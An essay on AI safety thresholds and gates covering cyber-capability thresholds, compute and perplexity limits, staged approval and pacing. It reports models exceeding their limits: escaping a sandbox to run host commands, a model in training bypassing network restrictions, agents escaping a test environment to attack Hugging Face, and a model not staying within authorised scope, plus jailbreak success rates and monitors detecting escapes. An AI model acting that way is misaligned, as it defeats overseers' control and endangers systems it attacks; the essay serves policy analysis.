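On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber attack. On 1 September, it decided that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the break-in.

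Astra scored 100 per cent on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI feared that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. The company therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had escaped the sandbox in only slightly more than half of the *ExploitBench* cases.

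According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI released Astra within days and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The threshold had delayed parts of the model's development and release by several weeks while OpenAI strengthened its protections, and after that it only restricted access to the capability.

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals. Other software checks requests and suspends accounts, so the true risk is lower. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards, which a model without the capability would not need, may also slow or stop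 tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework that set the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching levels that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automating AI research in April and again in July, saying that the threshold had been hard to apply in practice. Both companies had real reasons to improve their definitions. But a developer that sets its own threshold can also change it when a model reaches it, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change fixes a flawed definition or is an excuse to proceed.

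### The record from September to December 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet through a fault in the system that translates website names into addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause delayed progress but did not remove anything the models had already learned.

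OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision in September. This was a gate on the model's behaviour, and it kept the public from using capabilities the model already had.

OpenAI continued to develop cyber tools after restricting Astra's cyber features. Its *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, which it presents as an advance in cybersecurity agents, on 5 November, about two months after the restriction. Such restrictions do not amount to prevention, because they can end once a developer trusts its safeguards.

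At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research later ones. Unlike the thresholds described above, the pretraining delay postponed capabilities before any model had them. But no test result triggered it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay proactive and said it was not a response to a particular risk.

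Six weeks is about a third of the recent doubling time of models' time horizons. That could be enough to move staff to security work and better protect the weights, as Anthropic planned, but it would not delay a capability for long. Anthropic seems to think thresholds alone are not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the company's October roadmap, rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with a rule about the pace of research.

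*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) replied that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and so encourages others to race too. Both positions can be true on the available record, since Anthropic delayed its next model but continued to update its most capable ones during the autumn.

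No developer in these cases stopped a model at a prerequisite or gave up a dangerous capability for good. The public record may miss some successes, since a company that abandoned a line of training would have little reason to announce it. But the record is fullest on cyber attack, and there successive models went from finding flaws to exploiting well-protected systems while the policies were in force.

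### A limit that needs no list of prerequisites

A developer or government that does not know the prerequisites of a dangerous capability could limit general ability instead. Many dangerous capabilities seem to depend on it, and Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports this. If every route to a dangerous capability requires a high level of general ability, that level is a cut set by itself, and keeping systems below it blocks every route, including those nobody has imagined.

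Training computation is the easiest stand-in for general ability to measure in advance. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes two limits on it. Developers could train freely up to a *danger threshold*, beyond which they would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Only a single international institution could train models above a higher *moratorium threshold*, which he would set at 10^24 operations, roughly the amount he associates with ChatGPT. Governments could enforce this because such training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few data centres have.

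Limiting general ability also makes models much less useful. A limit low enough to rule out unaided network attacks would probably rule out a model that finds the same flaws for defenders. Miotti replies that the vast majority of AI development uses far less computation than his limit and could go on as before. The limit would then spare most projects, but not the most capable general systems, from which people might gain the most. It might also miss a small model trained for one dangerous purpose.

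A fixed limit on training computation becomes weaker every year because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold annual gain in efficiency as an example. At that rate, a developer using 10^24 operations could reach an ability after one year that would previously have required 3 × 10^24, and after two years one that would have required 9 × 10^24.

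| Years after the limit begins | What a run at the limit is worth with the original methods | Limit needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 81 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After a little over four years, a run at the original limit would achieve as much as a run a hundred times larger would have when the limit was set. Miotti accepts that his institution would have to update the limits for this reason. But each time it lowers the limit, more computers become capable of a forbidden run, and enforcement gets harder. The limit might slow the search for better methods if researchers need large experiments to find them. It also doesn't cover gains made after training, from tools and longer reasoning.

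OpenAI has proposed measuring ability more directly. An AI-assisted summary of its post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before going further at each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests judging when a model reaches a threshold partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well it predicts text. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or what would count as passing.

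Perplexity has an advantage over computation as a measure because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. It is less suited to the later stages of training, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, which is presumably why OpenAI would use other tests as well.

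### Approval before each stage of training

Governments could also require developers to get permission before each stage, whatever the order of capabilities turns out to be. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the American aviation regulator's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computation would first apply for authorisation, stating the model's design, its security measures and how its capabilities were likely to progress. The regulator would monitor the run and specify the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The model could go on sale only after meeting every requirement.

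Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Between 2010 and the proposal's publication, American commercial flights caused only two deaths, with more than ten million flights a year. But engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash. *Certified Safe* says one of the main challenges is that regulators would need a complete list of requirements for AI and a reliable experiment to test each one. It also warns that a company might use an unapproved model internally.

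*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes more gates inside the developer, in this case a project run by the United States government. There would be checkpoints before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff use the model and before it gains access to further systems or data. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case to a board, which could approve the next stage only by a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause.

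This is the fullest version of staged development in any of these proposals, and it requires evidence of safety at each stage rather than a capability hierarchy. That evidence is hard to supply. At the first checkpoint no model exists, so the safety case must rest on a forecast of what training will produce. At later checkpoints, an argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous relies on the same tests and prerequisites as before. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before developers can train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Miotti also admits that experts don't know how to show that an advanced system is safe. A strict board would therefore often refuse permission, and the scheme would act as a general limit until the research was done.

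OpenAI adopted something similar for itself in 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. The company says these requirements slow its releases. Both reviews come after much of the training, so they control who can use a model's capabilities. They would stop a model from acquiring a capability only if OpenAI also made further training conditional on the results.

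Miotti objects to voluntary policies because developers set the rules, judge their own compliance and face no penalty for breaking them. He also argues that such policies treat a model as safe until tests prove it dangerous. This second objection is partly out of date for Anthropic, which in 2024 began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. The first still applies, since in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to pause, for how long and under which version of their rules.

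### What a delay is worth

Even a perfect gate at one company would not control what others build. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that models whose weights anyone can download trailed the frontier by about four months. If that gap applied to a particular dangerous capability and a developer withheld it for six months, a similar one would be freely available about two months before the withholding period ended.

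The gap is in overall ability, so it may be longer for a specialised skill such as exploit writing, in which Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. The gap might also change if the leaders slowed down, because followers who rely on their own research would catch up, while those who learn from the leaders' methods and outputs would have less to copy. A delay by one company gains the most time when other companies delay too, which is why Amodei, OpenAI and Miotti all call for common rules.

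Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. With a threshold, testers know what to look for and security staff know what to build. He also wants developers to act when a cheaper test suggests that a model is getting close, which leaves a margin for error. An approximate order of capabilities is enough for this. If models usually learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them, a developer that sees the first skill improving has reason to start preparing for the second, even though some models may learn them in the opposite order.

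OpenAI's experience offers some support, because its pauses gave it time to build monitoring that worked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company tested the new monitoring on the records of the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because the designers knew what had happened. The September incident was a fairer test. The system flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

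The warning was less effective. OpenAI had treated a model as High in February, seven months before it declared Astra Critical, and it strengthened the safeguards on its products with each launch in between. But it had not protected its own testing environment to the same standard by July, when its agents escaped from that environment.
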